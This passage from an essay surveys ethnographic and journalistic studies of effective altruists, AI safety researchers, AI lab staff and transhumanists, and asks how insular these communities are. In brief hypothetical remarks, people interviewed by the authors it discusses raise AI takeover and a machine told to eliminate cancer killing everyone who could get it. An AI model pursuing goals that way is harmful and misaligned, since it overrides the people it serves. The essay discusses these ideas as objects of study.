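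Suppose members who put AI first get more invitations and better jobs than members who put malaria first. The belief that AI should come first would then spread whether or not it was right. As Chivers warned, this wouldn't show that the belief was wrong, but members who found it out would know which of their opinions to check again.

The members who commented under *I want an ethnography of EA* weren't sure they needed an anthropologist. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism wanted people to write openly about how they chose charities, and guessed that more than 90 per cent of those who had joined Giving What We Can, a campaign whose members pledge a tenth of their income, had no distinct reasoning of their own behind the choice. Others replied that people tend to publish the reasons that make them look good, and might speak more freely to a researcher who changed their names.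 Gleiberman, by contrast, relied on members' posts and interviewed nobody.

Another commenter doubted that prominent members would cooperate, and asked "who actually wants to be surveilled and critiqued". Ordinary members seem to have been easier to approach. When social anthropology students from the University of Edinburgh, posting as alana uoestudy2021, looked for volunteers on the forum, someone welcomed them and asked to see any earlier research, but they had none.

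One person in the thread had worried for some time that EA would go through something like a church split, and recalled that Giles Fraser, an Anglican priest and journalist, had described the London group's atmosphere as "an evangelical youth group". In *It's called effective altruism* (2017), Fraser praised the movement for caring more about what recipients gain than about how donors feel, though he found its utilitarian philosophy inadequate. A youth group is earnest, friendly and keen to recruit, and most of its members eventually leave without anyone stopping them. Fraser's comparison therefore suggests strong belief and belonging, without suggesting much control.

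### Dan Artus and the heretical knot

The thread also turned up two existing studies, Nick Philips's 2015 thesis *Rational Faith* and Dan Artus's *Radical consequence and heretical knots* (2018). The latter, an unpublished student dissertation, describes the London branch of the movement and draws on interviews with members and visits to their events. A week after Elmore's request, Milan Griffes (2019) posted a link to the dissertation on the forum, where other members quoted long passages and tried to work out what they meant.

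Artus's informants first used data to work out where their help would do the most good and, in his view, felt empathy for the people concerned afterwards. Most people help someone because they have met that person or feel for them. Artus rejects the common complaint that effective altruists don't see people at all, and writes that nobody could accuse the ones he met of not caring. He calls the tangle of data, ethics, reason and empathy in their lives a "heretical knot", because it goes against what other people think kindness is. According to Artus, outsiders object to the kind of person effective altruists' habits add up to, rather than to any single habit.

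David Nash, who had found the dissertation, said more plainly that effective altruists are always second-guessing themselves and burning out because a person could always do more good. This is narrower than what Artus meant, but it fits his remark that members were answering an "inexhaustible and radical ethical demand", whose only theoretical limit was the point at which they could give no more. One less patient reader got little out of the first chapter, and another complained that Artus ends by saying that this way of life has "profound limitations" without naming them.

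Artus did find some charisma in Michael Plant, a happiness researcher from Oxford who struck him as equal parts Thor and Californian surfer, but Plant was a visiting speaker at the London group. Artus thought data had the authority to "dictate the course of one's very life", and in practice that authority belonged to the organisations that collect the data. A member he calls Claire relied on charity evaluators because they had done more research than she ever could. Most people choose a washing machine in the same way, and it is sensible for a small donor. It also makes the evaluators very powerful, since hardly anyone who follows their advice will check it.

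### A guilty pleasure

Artus draws on the anthropological idea of ethical self-formation, the work people do on their feelings and habits to become who they think they should be. The philosopher Michel Foucault called the methods "technologies of the self", and a typical one is keeping a diary to examine one's conscience. Claire tried to keep emotion out of her moral decisions, but she told Artus that members commonly used emotion on purpose, for instance by watching videos of factory farms when they needed motivation.

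One informant described giving to a local charity as a guilty pleasure that supplied an "empathic hit" and was about as serious as buying an ice-cream. Nobody had forbidden the donation, and the informant enjoyed making it, but a small kindness to a neighbour had come to count as a treat to be rationed. Artus's concept covers this kind of influence, which a list of cult warning signs about sleep, money and isolation would miss.

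This self-discipline doesn't show whether the influence is harmful, since monks and marathon runners also train themselves to distrust their appetites. To learn whether other people's disapproval enforces the discipline, an ethnographer would need to watch how other members react when someone announces a large gift to the local hospice without apologising.

Artus's best evidence about leaving is a volunteer he calls Sarah. She disliked what she saw as elitism in the group, and found the future it offered her incompatible with the person she wanted to be. She left, thanking the others for their time. A forum member recognised her as one of those people who don't dispute EA's logic but can't see themselves as the high-earning hero of a story about such unequal wealth. Her exit was very different from the end of Leverage Research, where people lost their work and most of their friends at once.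 But she is only one person, and the same forum member wasn't sure how much of the London community Artus had captured.

Other Londoners would find it odd to compare a local gift to an ice-cream. Wibisono's *Doing One's Part* is an anthropological study of volunteering in the city's soup kitchens and shelters. At 15 she had reasoned like an effective altruist: after spending a day building houses with other pupils, she noticed that professional builders did the same work in hours, and thought the pupils should have stuck to raising money. In London she met a retired man who had volunteered at a shelter for eight years running. He thought he might be volunteering because, when he was young, he used to ignore phone calls from his aunt, who has since died.

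Wibisono connects such motives with "ordinary ethics", a term some anthropologists use for the moral judgements people make in everyday life without a general theory. On this view, the man's evenings at the shelter matter partly because they repair a relationship, a benefit nobody can measure on the same scale as malaria nets. Wibisono credits effective altruists with exposing the dangers of sentimentality. Her essay isn't a study of them, but it makes it easier to see what Artus's informant gave up by learning to treat local kindness as an indulgence.

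### A lifestyle movement

Joanna Wiaterek wrote *Being an EA*, her undergraduate dissertation in social anthropology, between August 2022 and May 2023. She used a few ethnographic examples from several countries and says she can't generalise from them to the whole movement. She argues that EA is a lifestyle movement, meaning one that tries to change society mainly through how its members live. Vegans, for example, act through their everyday choices about food rather than through strikes or negotiations, as a trade union does.

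34th Street (2026), a student magazine that visited the revived EA club at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a philosopher named Berkey, who later helped to establish effective altruism in academia. As a student, he decided to live mainly on cheap ramen and shave "as infrequently as possible" so that he could give the savings to people he would never meet. The first EA organisations were only starting to appear when he was finishing his doctorate, so no EA group could have pressed him into it. So when a member lives this way today, we can't assume that other members are making them do it.

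Wiaterek also argues that effective altruists' giving resembles sharing. Anthropologists often distinguish sharing from gifts, which usually leave the recipient owing something, if only a gift in return. When hunters divide an animal among everyone in the camp, people take a portion because they are there and need to eat, and they owe nothing for it. Wiaterek thinks effective altruists extend this kind of sharing to people who live far away or aren't born yet. This would explain why effective altruists care so little about being thanked.

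The comparison has one important limit. Somebody in the camp who gets no meat can ask for it and complain loudly if the hunters refuse, but a family in Malawi has no way to ask an effective altruist for anything, and future people certainly can't. The donor alone decides who needs what. Artus quotes the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, who wrote that the movement shuts out the people who are "its central objects of concern".

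FTX collapsed about three months after Wiaterek began, and she recorded some of its effects on members' willingness to identify with the movement. If EA is a lifestyle movement, as she says, a person could stop calling themselves an EA but keep donating and following the diet, so it would be hard to say who had left. She writes sympathetically and seems to count herself as an EA, since she hoped the personal stories would inspire "other EAs". She also wanted community organisers to read her work.

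### Conversion

Sarah Paust, a doctoral candidate in anthropology at UCLA, is studying how individuals are "(re)made into effective altruists" in the United States, the Netherlands and other places. She also wants to know what happens to wider ideas of the good when a movement promotes "rational compassion". She has no findings to report yet.

She borrows the idea of conversion from the study of religion. Anthropologists usually describe conversion as slower and more active than popular accounts of brainwashing, in which a group acts on a passive recruit. Converts pick up a vocabulary, make new friends, and gradually retell their own past so that it leads up to the new belief. Someone who once gave to a donkey sanctuary might come to describe the donation as something they did before they thought about effectiveness. A researcher can observe parts of this process, such as who taught the newcomer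 the vocabulary and which old friendships lapsed.

A drawback of the term is that it treats a change of mind about charity as a religious event before anyone has studied whether it is one. It would be an odd word for a doctor who changes a prescription after reading a trial. Paust's project description already attributes a "techno-utopian vision" to effective altruists, which seems a poor fit for members who only fund malaria nets. She may revise this after finishing her fieldwork.

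The philosophers Sebo and Paul (2019) discuss a related problem in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, which is how to make choices that will change what you value. For example, a student who loves music might consider joining an EA group. If she joins, she will probably end up caring less about music and more about preventing pandemics. Five years later she works on vaccines and is glad she joined, although by her old values she threw away the thing she loved. Sebo and Paul ask whether she should decide only by the values she has now or also give weight to the ones she will have later.

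The same difficulty affects anyone who judges the movement by asking its members whether they are happy. Their contentment is good evidence that nobody is keeping them there by force, but weaker evidence that joining was good for them, because joining may have changed what they count as good. Leaving may likewise have changed how former members judge their time in the movement.

### Harry Levov at the conference

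The essayist Harry Levov went to the Effective Altruism Global conference in New York in October 2025. *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026) opens at a Sheraton near Times Square, where a young man gives him a shirt with Victorian-style drawings of birds. According to the captions, the world is awful, it is better than it was, and it can still be much better.

Levov writes about conversion without an academic framework. He calls Singer's most famous thought experiment the "Parable of the Shallow Pond". Singer argues that if you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a pond, you should also make small sacrifices to save children who are dying far away. Levov says hearing this is a turning point for many young effective altruists.

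The parable did not persuade Levov at first. He heard it in a talk by Zachary Robinson, a prominent effective altruist, at a college near the farm where Levov was then working. He thought of objections so quickly that he hardly took in the rest of the talk. He wondered why he should give money to a stranger on the other side of the world. Back at the farm, he and his friends made every argument they could think of against effective altruism. One of them picked a ripe tomato and held it up as evidence that the world was a mysterious place. Levov tried hard to forget the parable, but it began to bother him.

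The tomato scene is one that an undergraduate ethnographer would be lucky to get. Levov can also describe how the argument felt while he was resisting it, which Artus had to piece together from interviews. He also describes an idea influencing someone whose friends all despised it, which is nearly the opposite of how the Unification Church treated its recruits.

But readers have only Levov's word that he resisted the argument at first, and conversion stories, like Augustine's, very often begin with the convert fighting the truth. A researcher like Paust could collect fifty such stories and ask whether members do resist at first or learn to say that they did. Paust is also limited by his setting, because people who travel to a conference for a weekend are likely to be keen on the movement and will be on good behaviour in front of strangers. Artus, by contrast, met Sarah because he was around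 the London group while she was deciding to leave.

### Who makes the numbers

In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) study how effective altruists judge what works in charity. Their article, published in *Economy and Society*, is the only peer-reviewed study of the group. The three social scientists had been working separately, and they combined their material over four years.

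| Field | Original interviews | Years | Added for the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected tropical diseases | 55 | 2013–2017 | 5 |
| Cultured meat | 76 | 2010–2023 | 20 |
| AI safety, existential risk and transhumanism | 46 | 2016–2021 | 15 |

Many of the 217 interviews were with scientists, officials and company founders who weren't effective altruists. Taillandier did hers in the Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. Only the research on cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells in a tank) included ethnographic observation. The article is therefore much stronger on how effective altruists justify spending money than on how they treat one another.

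The three use "metric work" for all the sorting and ranking done before a donor sees a number. In the early 2000s health campaigners invented the label "neglected tropical diseases" to draw attention to illnesses such as leprosy that got less money than malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, assessed research on these diseases for Giving What We Can. He included malaria, tuberculosis and HIV in the category because they too were short of money compared with other diseases. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked in tropical medicine. His choice was defensible, but it worked against the purpose for which the specialists had created the label.

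Effective altruists were often the first to doubt their own figures. Giving What We Can revised its estimate for deworming pills in 2012, after researchers found significant errors in the data behind it. One donor told the interviewers that he or she still gave mostly to malaria charities, because the huge expected values of longtermism were "kind of like magic numbers". Another said people had grown tired of expensive trials that showed barely any difference. Members of a closed sect don't usually speak this openly to a visiting sociologist. However, a donor risks nothing by saying such things anonymously, and an employee saying them to a funder would be stronger evidence of openness.

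Taillandier and colleagues also use the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of a future that technology will make possible and the society people want to live in when it arrives. Supporters of cultured meat imagine a burger that tastes as good as an ordinary one and costs no more. Everyone buys it and factory farms close, without anyone having to change their mind about animals. In this future, inventors and investors bring about moral progress, and the public only has to buy their products. Effective altruists who work on tropical diseases have a more mundane picture. The pills and nets already exist and somebody has to deliver them, which one interviewee called "more like a supply line thing".

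Both groups rank causes by how large a problem is, how easily more money would help, and how few others are working on it. But they want different things from technology, and Taillandier and colleagues conclude that EA contains two conflicting ideals of philanthropy, one relying on bold investors who back a breakthrough and the other on experts who improve the world steadily. This counts against Becker's treatment of the whole movement as a single faith in technological salvation. It also makes the turn towards AI look more like the outcome of an argument among effective altruists than a plan their leaders had from the start. The interviews partly support Gleiberman too, since a researcher at Open Philanthropy spoke of "a little bit of a disconnect" between leaders who had moved towards existential risk and the rest of the community.

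Specialists in cultured meat had mixed feelings about their effective altruist funders. One scientist was "very uncomfortable with the amount of dogmatic thinking in EA" but admitted that it had brought in a lot of money. Another critic described people sitting in a room, deciding how best to spend money in a field where they had no expertise, and justifying it with a tiny equation. These complaints are useful because they come from people who had dealt with effective altruists but didn't belong to the movement. The critics complain of arrogance, and none of them describes coercion.

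On AI, effective altruists had no settled body of experts to contradict. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. He agreed with many of its most controversial views, but he knew little about AI, and few of the people who should have known more had endorsed the institute. By 2016, when he was running Open Philanthropy, he had decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody he knew of had clearly thought harder about the danger than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. On this view, the lack of outside endorsement, which had been his main objection to MIRI, mattered much less, though he may have been right that the subject was too new to have experts.

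A fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute told the interviewers that counting future people made malaria and deworming look less important, and that the argument was speculative. Without being accused of anything, he said he hoped it was "not the fad of a weird longtermist cult" and that he and his colleagues were following the evidence.

Money and reputation could also push people away from these beliefs. A computer science professor said that if he were a better person, he might spend more time on AI safety. But his colleagues considered it a fringe topic, and he would lose the funding that supported his students. Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI safety research between 2016 and 2023, so a researcher who depends on that money now has a financial reason not to question these beliefs.

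## Fieldwork among AI safety researchers and lab staff

The AI safety field that Open Philanthropy was funding had its own forums, prizes and careers advice. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy described these in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in First Monday in 2024. Ahmed had met effective altruists at AI events throughout her doctorate at Berkeley and thought them close-knit but marginal. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), she says she chose the subject in 2022 because Bankman-Fried's money could give effective altruists much more influence. The field kept growing after FTX collapsed.

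### One culture, studied alone

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularized the idea of an epistemic culture. She spent years among particle physicists and molecular biologists and found that they established facts in quite different ways. The physicists worked in huge teams and spent much of their effort measuring their detectors' errors, while a biologist whose experiment failed would usually vary the procedure and try again. Every field has an epistemic culture, so saying that AI safety has one is not a criticism.

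Ahmed and colleagues also use the term "epistemic community" for people who share values as well as methods of producing knowledge. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one such community, and that its moral convictions are now hard to separate from its claims to knowledge. The community is sustained by online community-building, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

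Unlike Knorr Cetina, who compared two sciences, Ahmed and colleagues studied only one field. They mention AI ethics, whose researchers study present harms such as biased algorithms and often appear in the press as opponents of AI safety, but they say they won't explore such parallel communities in depth because they want to describe AI safety richly. This is reasonable for an early study, but the paper therefore can't show whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or any other young field with its own jargon and funders.

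The paper appeared in a special issue alongside Gebru and Torres's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The editors told Hendrix that they had collected papers that were struggling to get published, partly because earlier reviewers thought they were too negative or generalised too much. The contributors then reviewed one another's work in what one editor called a "supportive peer review process", which critics of AI safety would probably call insular if AI safety researchers did it.

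For this study, Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues worked mainly from what the community puts online, starting with projects that FTX's Future Fund had paid for. The study therefore isn't an ethnography in the full sense, though UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* calls her "a careful ethnographer". Its method is closer to Gleiberman's reading of forum posts than to Artus's visits to the London group. The team also interviewed people who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values, but Princeton CITP lists that as a separate project. Ahmed was still presenting the interview findings as preliminary in May 2025, according to Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025). She has said that most of the people she interviewed were "very earnest" and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists.

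### From student to contributor

The paper opens with an imaginary student to show how online community-building works. She is studying computer science at an American university and worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed lists the other standard books, including MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Ord's *The Precipice*.

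The student then finds the forums, where people debate how to do the most good. She learns to rank causes as effective altruists do, partly by how few people work on them. AI safety used to score very well on that measure. Ahmed thinks it no longer should, given how much money the field now receives.

The student then moves on to careers advice and training. 80,000 Hours has a job board she can search by cause, with openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. She can also apply for a fellowship or a boot camp, where she will meet people already in the field. When she has an idea of her own, she can post it on a forum without waiting for peer review, and other members may quickly build on it. LessWrong readers also vote on posts, and the votes of well-regarded members count for more. If other people use her post, she can show it to an employer who reads the same forum.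 By this stage she may be working on alignment at a company such as Anthropic, where Ahmed suggests the salary might be $400,000.

Nobody forces the student to take any of these steps, and a young economist also needs the right books, mentors and conferences. But in AI safety, the same circle can supply her reading list, her careers advice, the first audience for her research and perhaps her grant. She could become an accepted contributor without persuading anyone who doubted the danger. She is hypothetical, so her story can't show how many real students lose interest halfway, or what happens to those who do.

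### Forecasts, papers and prizes

Forecasters in the community estimate when human-level AI will arrive and how likely it is to kill everyone. People repeat these estimates more readily than the arguments behind them. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at a forum on AI asking guests for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability of disaster. Outsiders can check a forecast that comes with a date, but nobody can check a probability of extinction in this way. In 2024 Ahmed wondered what people who expected utopia or disaster within three to five years would say when the time was up. The first of those deadlines is in 2027.

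The field's research papers do not always reach outsiders. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers left behind academia's problems, and perhaps some of its strengths, when they built their own institutions. A reader who replied agreed, and added that researchers who speak mainly to one another never learn to explain their work to anyone else. The reader complained of technical papers published in raw form and of appeals to abstract calculations about billions of future lives, and thought climate scientists had at least made their research understandable.

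Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers. Nine seriously discussed their own limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The study is a small pilot that Navaie coded alone, and new papers have usually not been out long enough for anyone to replicate them.

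People in the field also decide which research counts as safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, observe that researchers and organisations tend to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. The natural definition is broader and would cover any work that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on biased hiring software. Under the narrower definition, someone could study other harms of AI for years and not be considered a safety researcher.

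Prize competitions invite arguments from anyone, but insiders often do the judging. When Open Philanthropy announced an essay contest in March 2023 to test its views on AI, a commenter said that judges with more varied perspectives would make it more credible. Jason Schukraft, replying for the funder under *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, admitted that he too worried about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview. He saw a danger with the other entries "that we fail to recognize an excellent point" because it came in an unfamiliar style. The funder considered outside judges but kept the judging in-house. Schukraft was trying to open up a closed epistemic culture, and his reply is the best description of one that I know.

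### Monoculture or trading zone

By 2025 Ahmed was describing the result as an "epistemic monoculture". An insider's study, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), suggests that this exaggerates. The interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts how AI might go wrong and what the field should do about it. Many gave the traditional answer, that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to this view than expected. However, all 17 were already experts in the field, so they could disagree about nearly everything else and still agree that AI safety is worth a career.

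*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, describes AI safety as a "trading zone" in which universities, companies, non-profits and governments work together without sharing all of one another's assumptions. It draws on published experiments, co-author networks and job advertisements. Many of the experiments stage a small version of a speculative danger, which gives people from different institutions something concrete to discuss. In the networks, researchers with mixed credentials connect academia and industry. This evidence fits poorly with the idea of a sealed community, though all those institutions could still be adopting the same few ideas.

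Ahmed's research drew little reaction on LessWrong, where a member posted the abstract and introduction and got three comments. One reader found the text hard to read and couldn't find the main point. The member apologised and explained that it wasn't their own paper, and the third comment was about formatting. Nobody disputed or defended the argument. The lack of debate could be a sign of insularity, but most scientists ignore the sociologists who study them. Outside the community, Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* relies on the paper to explain what drives much of the field's research.

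### Ahmed's later work

Ahmed both studies and criticises the field. Speaking to Hendrix, she warned policymakers about the "manufactured urgency of AI safety". According to the notes to a later podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she believes that the community sustains itself by continually reproducing this urgency, and that much of it comes from American fear of China. But people who sincerely believe that a deadline is close will also sound urgent, so one can't tell from their tone whether the urgency is manufactured.

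For her earlier research, which she described to UCLA DataX, Ahmed interviewed people in China about the social credit system. She found a blacklist for those who had broken particular rules and ignored the courts, and local officials who were wary of relying on tech companies' data. Many Americans had believed that the government gave every citizen a morality score, so her interviews corrected a frightening story that outsiders told about a group they didn't know. Her unpublished interviews with alignment researchers could also correct outsiders' beliefs, or they could confirm what she already thinks.

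She has also begun fieldwork on the utopian and dystopian futures that American AI engineers imagine. Luma's *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* announces a talk on the subject but gives no findings. Fan fiction is a sensible place to look because Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel brought many people into the community.

### Jasmine Sun and the lab staff

Jasmine Sun is a writer in San Francisco who used to be a product manager at Substack and an AI policy researcher, according to Omidyar Network's *Jasmine Sun*. She calls her approach an "anthropology of disruption" and says it includes "eavesdropping at SF house parties". She also goes to conferences. For one project, she spoke with researchers from the leading AI companies about AI for an hour each, off the record. Some were friends and others were strangers. She described the results in a 2026 interview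 with 80,000 Hours.

Sun asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. They expected AI to displace huge numbers of workers within a few years. Sun adds that it isn't uncommon for researchers at these companies to think there is about a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everybody. She told them she probably wouldn't build something like that herself, and asked why they did.

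The more common answer was that the benefits are worth the risk. If AI goes well, they said, it will cure every disease, make goods very cheap and free people from work they hate. Others thought that somebody would build it anyway. Someone at Anthropic might fear the technology but reason that OpenAI and Google would continue without them, so they might as well stay, try to make it safer and earn a share of the wealth. Workers at every company can make the same argument about its competitors, which helps keep all the companies in the race. This reasoning is much closer to the moral absolution Becker describes than Mike Blume's sense of duty was.

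A smaller group didn't much mind whether people stayed in charge. One man at a conference workshop told Sun he worried about a future in which "the monkeys", meaning humans, were still running things. Another, whom she calls very influential, was more interested in what AIs would be doing with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. She doesn't think such views are common inside the companies.

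Her interviewer, Qureshi, suspected that some of this was posturing, and Sun partly agrees. Her New York Times essay was about the "permanent underclass", a term for people who will have no economic power once AI does all the work. She says most people who use the term are half joking, but she knows young people who took jobs at AI companies because they were afraid of ending up in that class. A friend at Berkeley told her that about half of the friend's doctoral cohort had decided to finish early and join the companies, and had chosen research that would help them get hired. Changing long-held career plans is better evidence of belief than joking about the underclass, although the salaries would also tempt people who don't believe the prediction.

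### What off-the-record talk can establish

Strictly speaking, a reporter may not publish off-the-record remarks, but Sun publishes some of them and conceals who made them. Anonymity lets people describe doubts they would never express in front of their employer, and it is a good way to learn which justifications people use. If a dozen people who don't know each other all struggle with the question about the 17-year-old, their companies' press officers probably didn't coach them.

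The method is much worse at showing how common a view is. Sun doesn't say how many people she interviewed, and she found some of them through her own friendships. Readers can't tell whether the man at the workshop was serious, or whether the "very influential" one affects what his colleagues build. An ethnographer who spent a year in the same office could see whether someone who fears AI ever delays a release because of it, but an hour is too short for that. Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, calls Sun "a journalist by trade but an anthropologist at heart", though her method is closer to journalism.

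She does try to check what she hears. When companies make a claim about AI, she asks independent experts whether they agree, and she interviews people from every side of a dispute. She also sometimes gives a draft to Claude, Anthropic's AI, and asks whether each group in it would consider the piece fair. Claude seems an odd choice for checking an article about AI companies, since one of them makes it. None of these checks can confirm a person's private motives, because the only evidence for them is usually what that person told her.

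### Closed to outside ideas, free to leave

Sun thinks AI researchers in San Francisco have lost touch with what other people want. Many of them look forward to endless leisure on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but she says the idea polls badly because most Americans want to work. Researchers who mix mainly with one another don't notice this, so even their hopeful stories about the future put people off.

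That is a serious weakness in people who make decisions for everyone else, but it doesn't mean anyone controls them. Companies have offered packages of around $100 million to hire researchers away from one another, and a person with offers like that can easily leave. Ahmed has met people in EA-branded clothing who told her they didn't accept all the movement's ideas but "really like the community". They evidently felt able to say so to a critic, and they could belong without agreeing with everything.

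A researcher who rejects the field's way of judging evidence may lose readers, a prize or a grant. A physicist who stopped measuring errors would lose the same things, but usually not a home and friends as well. People at Leverage Research had much more to lose, but neither Ahmed's websites nor Sun's hour-long conversations were likely to reveal that kind of dependence.

Outsiders also help keep the field closed. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had seen forum members advise one another not to mention a project's connection to EA, and she wants disclosure rules like those for tobacco-funded research. Sun reports that journalists mock colleagues who believe in existential risk, and that senior media people have dismissed reporters on an AI journalism fellowship as shills for Anthropic. Readers need to know who paid for research, but someone who expects ridicule for naming their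 funder has a reason to keep quiet about it and to spend more time with people who already agree with them.

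## Reporting on transhumanists and life-extension groups

The man who told Jasmine Sun he dreaded a future still run by "the monkeys" shared a wish that some transhumanists have had for decades. Journalists visited people who hoped to defeat death or merge with machines long before anyone wrote about the rationalists, who partly came from the same circles. Scholars followed, and have carefully considered whether such a movement is a religion.

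### Ed Regis and a young reader

*Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), by the philosophy professor Ed Regis, is about ideas that sound impossible but break no known law of nature. Regis heard one at a Los Alamos conference, where a speaker proposed taking the Sun apart. He thought it the stupidest idea he had ever heard and was furious that taxpayers were supporting such things, but when he read the paper, the idea began to seem plausible. He looked for more ideas like it for the book, using a rule that allowed homemade spaceships and robots smaller than a cell but excluded perpetual motion. He explained the rule in an interview with *Cryonics* magazine, which Henson (1992) reposted in *Cryonics background material available*.

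Cryonics got into Regis's book by accident. In January 1988 he was interviewing a rocket engineer, Bob Truax, who said he would like to have his head frozen one day. That same day, police took in Mike Darwin of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation for questioning. Alcor had frozen Dora Kent's head at the request of her son Saul, and the county coroner wanted to autopsy her brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought people could copy their minds into machines, gave a legal declaration that helped Alcor prevent the autopsy.

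Regis met almost everyone he wrote about. Rheingold, in *Great Mambo Chicken & The Transhuman Condition*, wrote that Regis "plays the role of an anthropologist" among several "technology cults". The cryonicists who reviewed Regis's book were delighted by its accuracy, much as rationalists were later delighted by the accuracy of Chivers's book. Reason's *Weird Science* (1991) compared Regis's subjects to medieval theologians discussing angels on a pin, but judged them harmless at worst because none of them wanted the government to impose a utopia. According to The New Atlantis, Regis gave only a few scattered pages to serious criticism.

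Regis told *Cryonics* that he was "a rather conventional, conservative guy" who had no wish to become a computer program. But Eliezer Yudkowsky read his book at age 10 or 11, and Yudkowsky (1998) told a mailing list that it was his first real introduction to transformational technology as something for the present and not only for science fiction. A month later, he joked that people should read Regis while young and uncritical, then a book on AI and mathematics, and finally a science-fiction story that would turn them into "a FANATIC". He had already done some recruiting himself. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, wrote to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, because the other Extropians on his mailing list had talked about contacting this person but nobody had.

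### Mark O'Connell's fear of death

Mark O'Connell, an Irish literary critic, had no training in science when he wrote *To Be a Machine* (2017). In The Millions' *Mark O'Connell Doesn't Want to Be a Cyborg* (2017), he says this tormented him, because he could feel that a claim was insane but couldn't say what was wrong with it. But becoming a father had made him think about how fragile life is, and he agreed with the transhumanists that having to die is outrageous.

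O'Connell used his own fear of death to understand the people he met. He wanted them to win him over, and he listened for what had made death intolerable to each of them. The New Atlantis' *Lives of the Immortalists* mentions a woman who had watched her grandmother decline while nobody regarded it as an illness, and Zoltan Istvan, who had nearly stepped on a land mine in Vietnam. O'Connell could understand why they wanted to escape death, but he could never see why anyone would want to exist as disembodied data, which seemed to him "a fate literally worse than death". His fear therefore helped him separate the ordinary wish not to die from the beliefs that transhumanists have built on it. The risk is that it also led him to see his own preoccupation with death in other people.

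Alcor had moved to Arizona since Regis's day. When O'Connell visited, its chief executive told him that cryonics was just an extension of emergency medicine. The building holds the head of the baseball player Ted Williams and, according to Vice's *February's Best Books, Gadgets, and VR Systems*, the remains of a former boyfriend of the chief executive's wife, which suggests that the cryonics community is small.

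Near Pittsburgh, O'Connell visited Grindhouse Wetware, a group of biohackers who put electronic devices under their skin to monitor their bodies or unlock a car. The Dublin Review of Books found them the most likeable people in the book. O'Connell thought the implants did very little and were closer to extreme body modification than to becoming a cyborg. The biohackers saw them as a step towards the Singularity.

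The book's climax is a road trip with Istvan, who campaigned for president in 2016 in a forty-foot bus made to look like a coffin. Istvan once suggested that Los Angeles spend its wheelchair-access money on robotic exoskeletons instead. In The Irish Times' *Who wants to live forever*, O'Connell said he liked Istvan "against my better judgment", and Istvan gave the book a good review on Amazon. Roen Horn, a young man who avoided alcohol and sex to preserve his body for the bliss he expected in the future, was also on the bus. O'Connell said he would have toned Horn down in a novel.

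Horn's abstinence is the clearest religious practice in the book, but he is one man who joined an unusually eccentric campaign. O'Connell's other religious comparisons depend more on his own choice of words. In the chapter on AI risk, which he adapted as the essay *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?* (O'Connell, 2017), he visits Nate Soares, who had just become executive director of MIRI. O'Connell describes Soares's "monkish skull" and calls the future he hopes for "digital grace". Soares talks like an engineer. He would like to run his mind on something other than "this quantity of meat", but he expects AI to kill him and everyone else first. He says that fewer than ten people in the world are working full-time to prevent this, four of them in his building, and that without such people "the default path is surely doom".

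O'Connell kept thinking about the phrase "default path" on the train home. He decided that this was exactly the apocalypse, and the redemption, that a computer programmer would imagine. Then he met Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, who shared Bostrom's worry about machines that follow instructions too literally. Russell's favourite example was King Midas, who got what he asked for and turned his own child to gold. A very capable machine told to eliminate cancer might kill every creature that could get it, because that would be the surest way.

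O'Connell sometimes thought the whole idea was a "narcissistic fantasy of heroism and control", and at other times he was sure that Soares was right. Chivers, pulled both ways by the same arguments, compared the odds of disaster with those of a road accident, but O'Connell didn't attempt a comparison like that. He finally settled for saying that the idea seemed "intuitively, poetically, mythologically right". That explains why the fear appeals to a self-described pessimist, but it doesn't help readers decide whether to share it.

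O'Connell says he noticed the connections between transhumanism and religion because, while writing the book, he was spending time with Catholic priests for a project he later abandoned. Los Angeles Review of Books' *To Be a Machine by Mark O'Connell* criticizes his "heavy-handedness" about religion and says transhumanism resembles it only in promising some form of immortality.

### A church and a community of immortals

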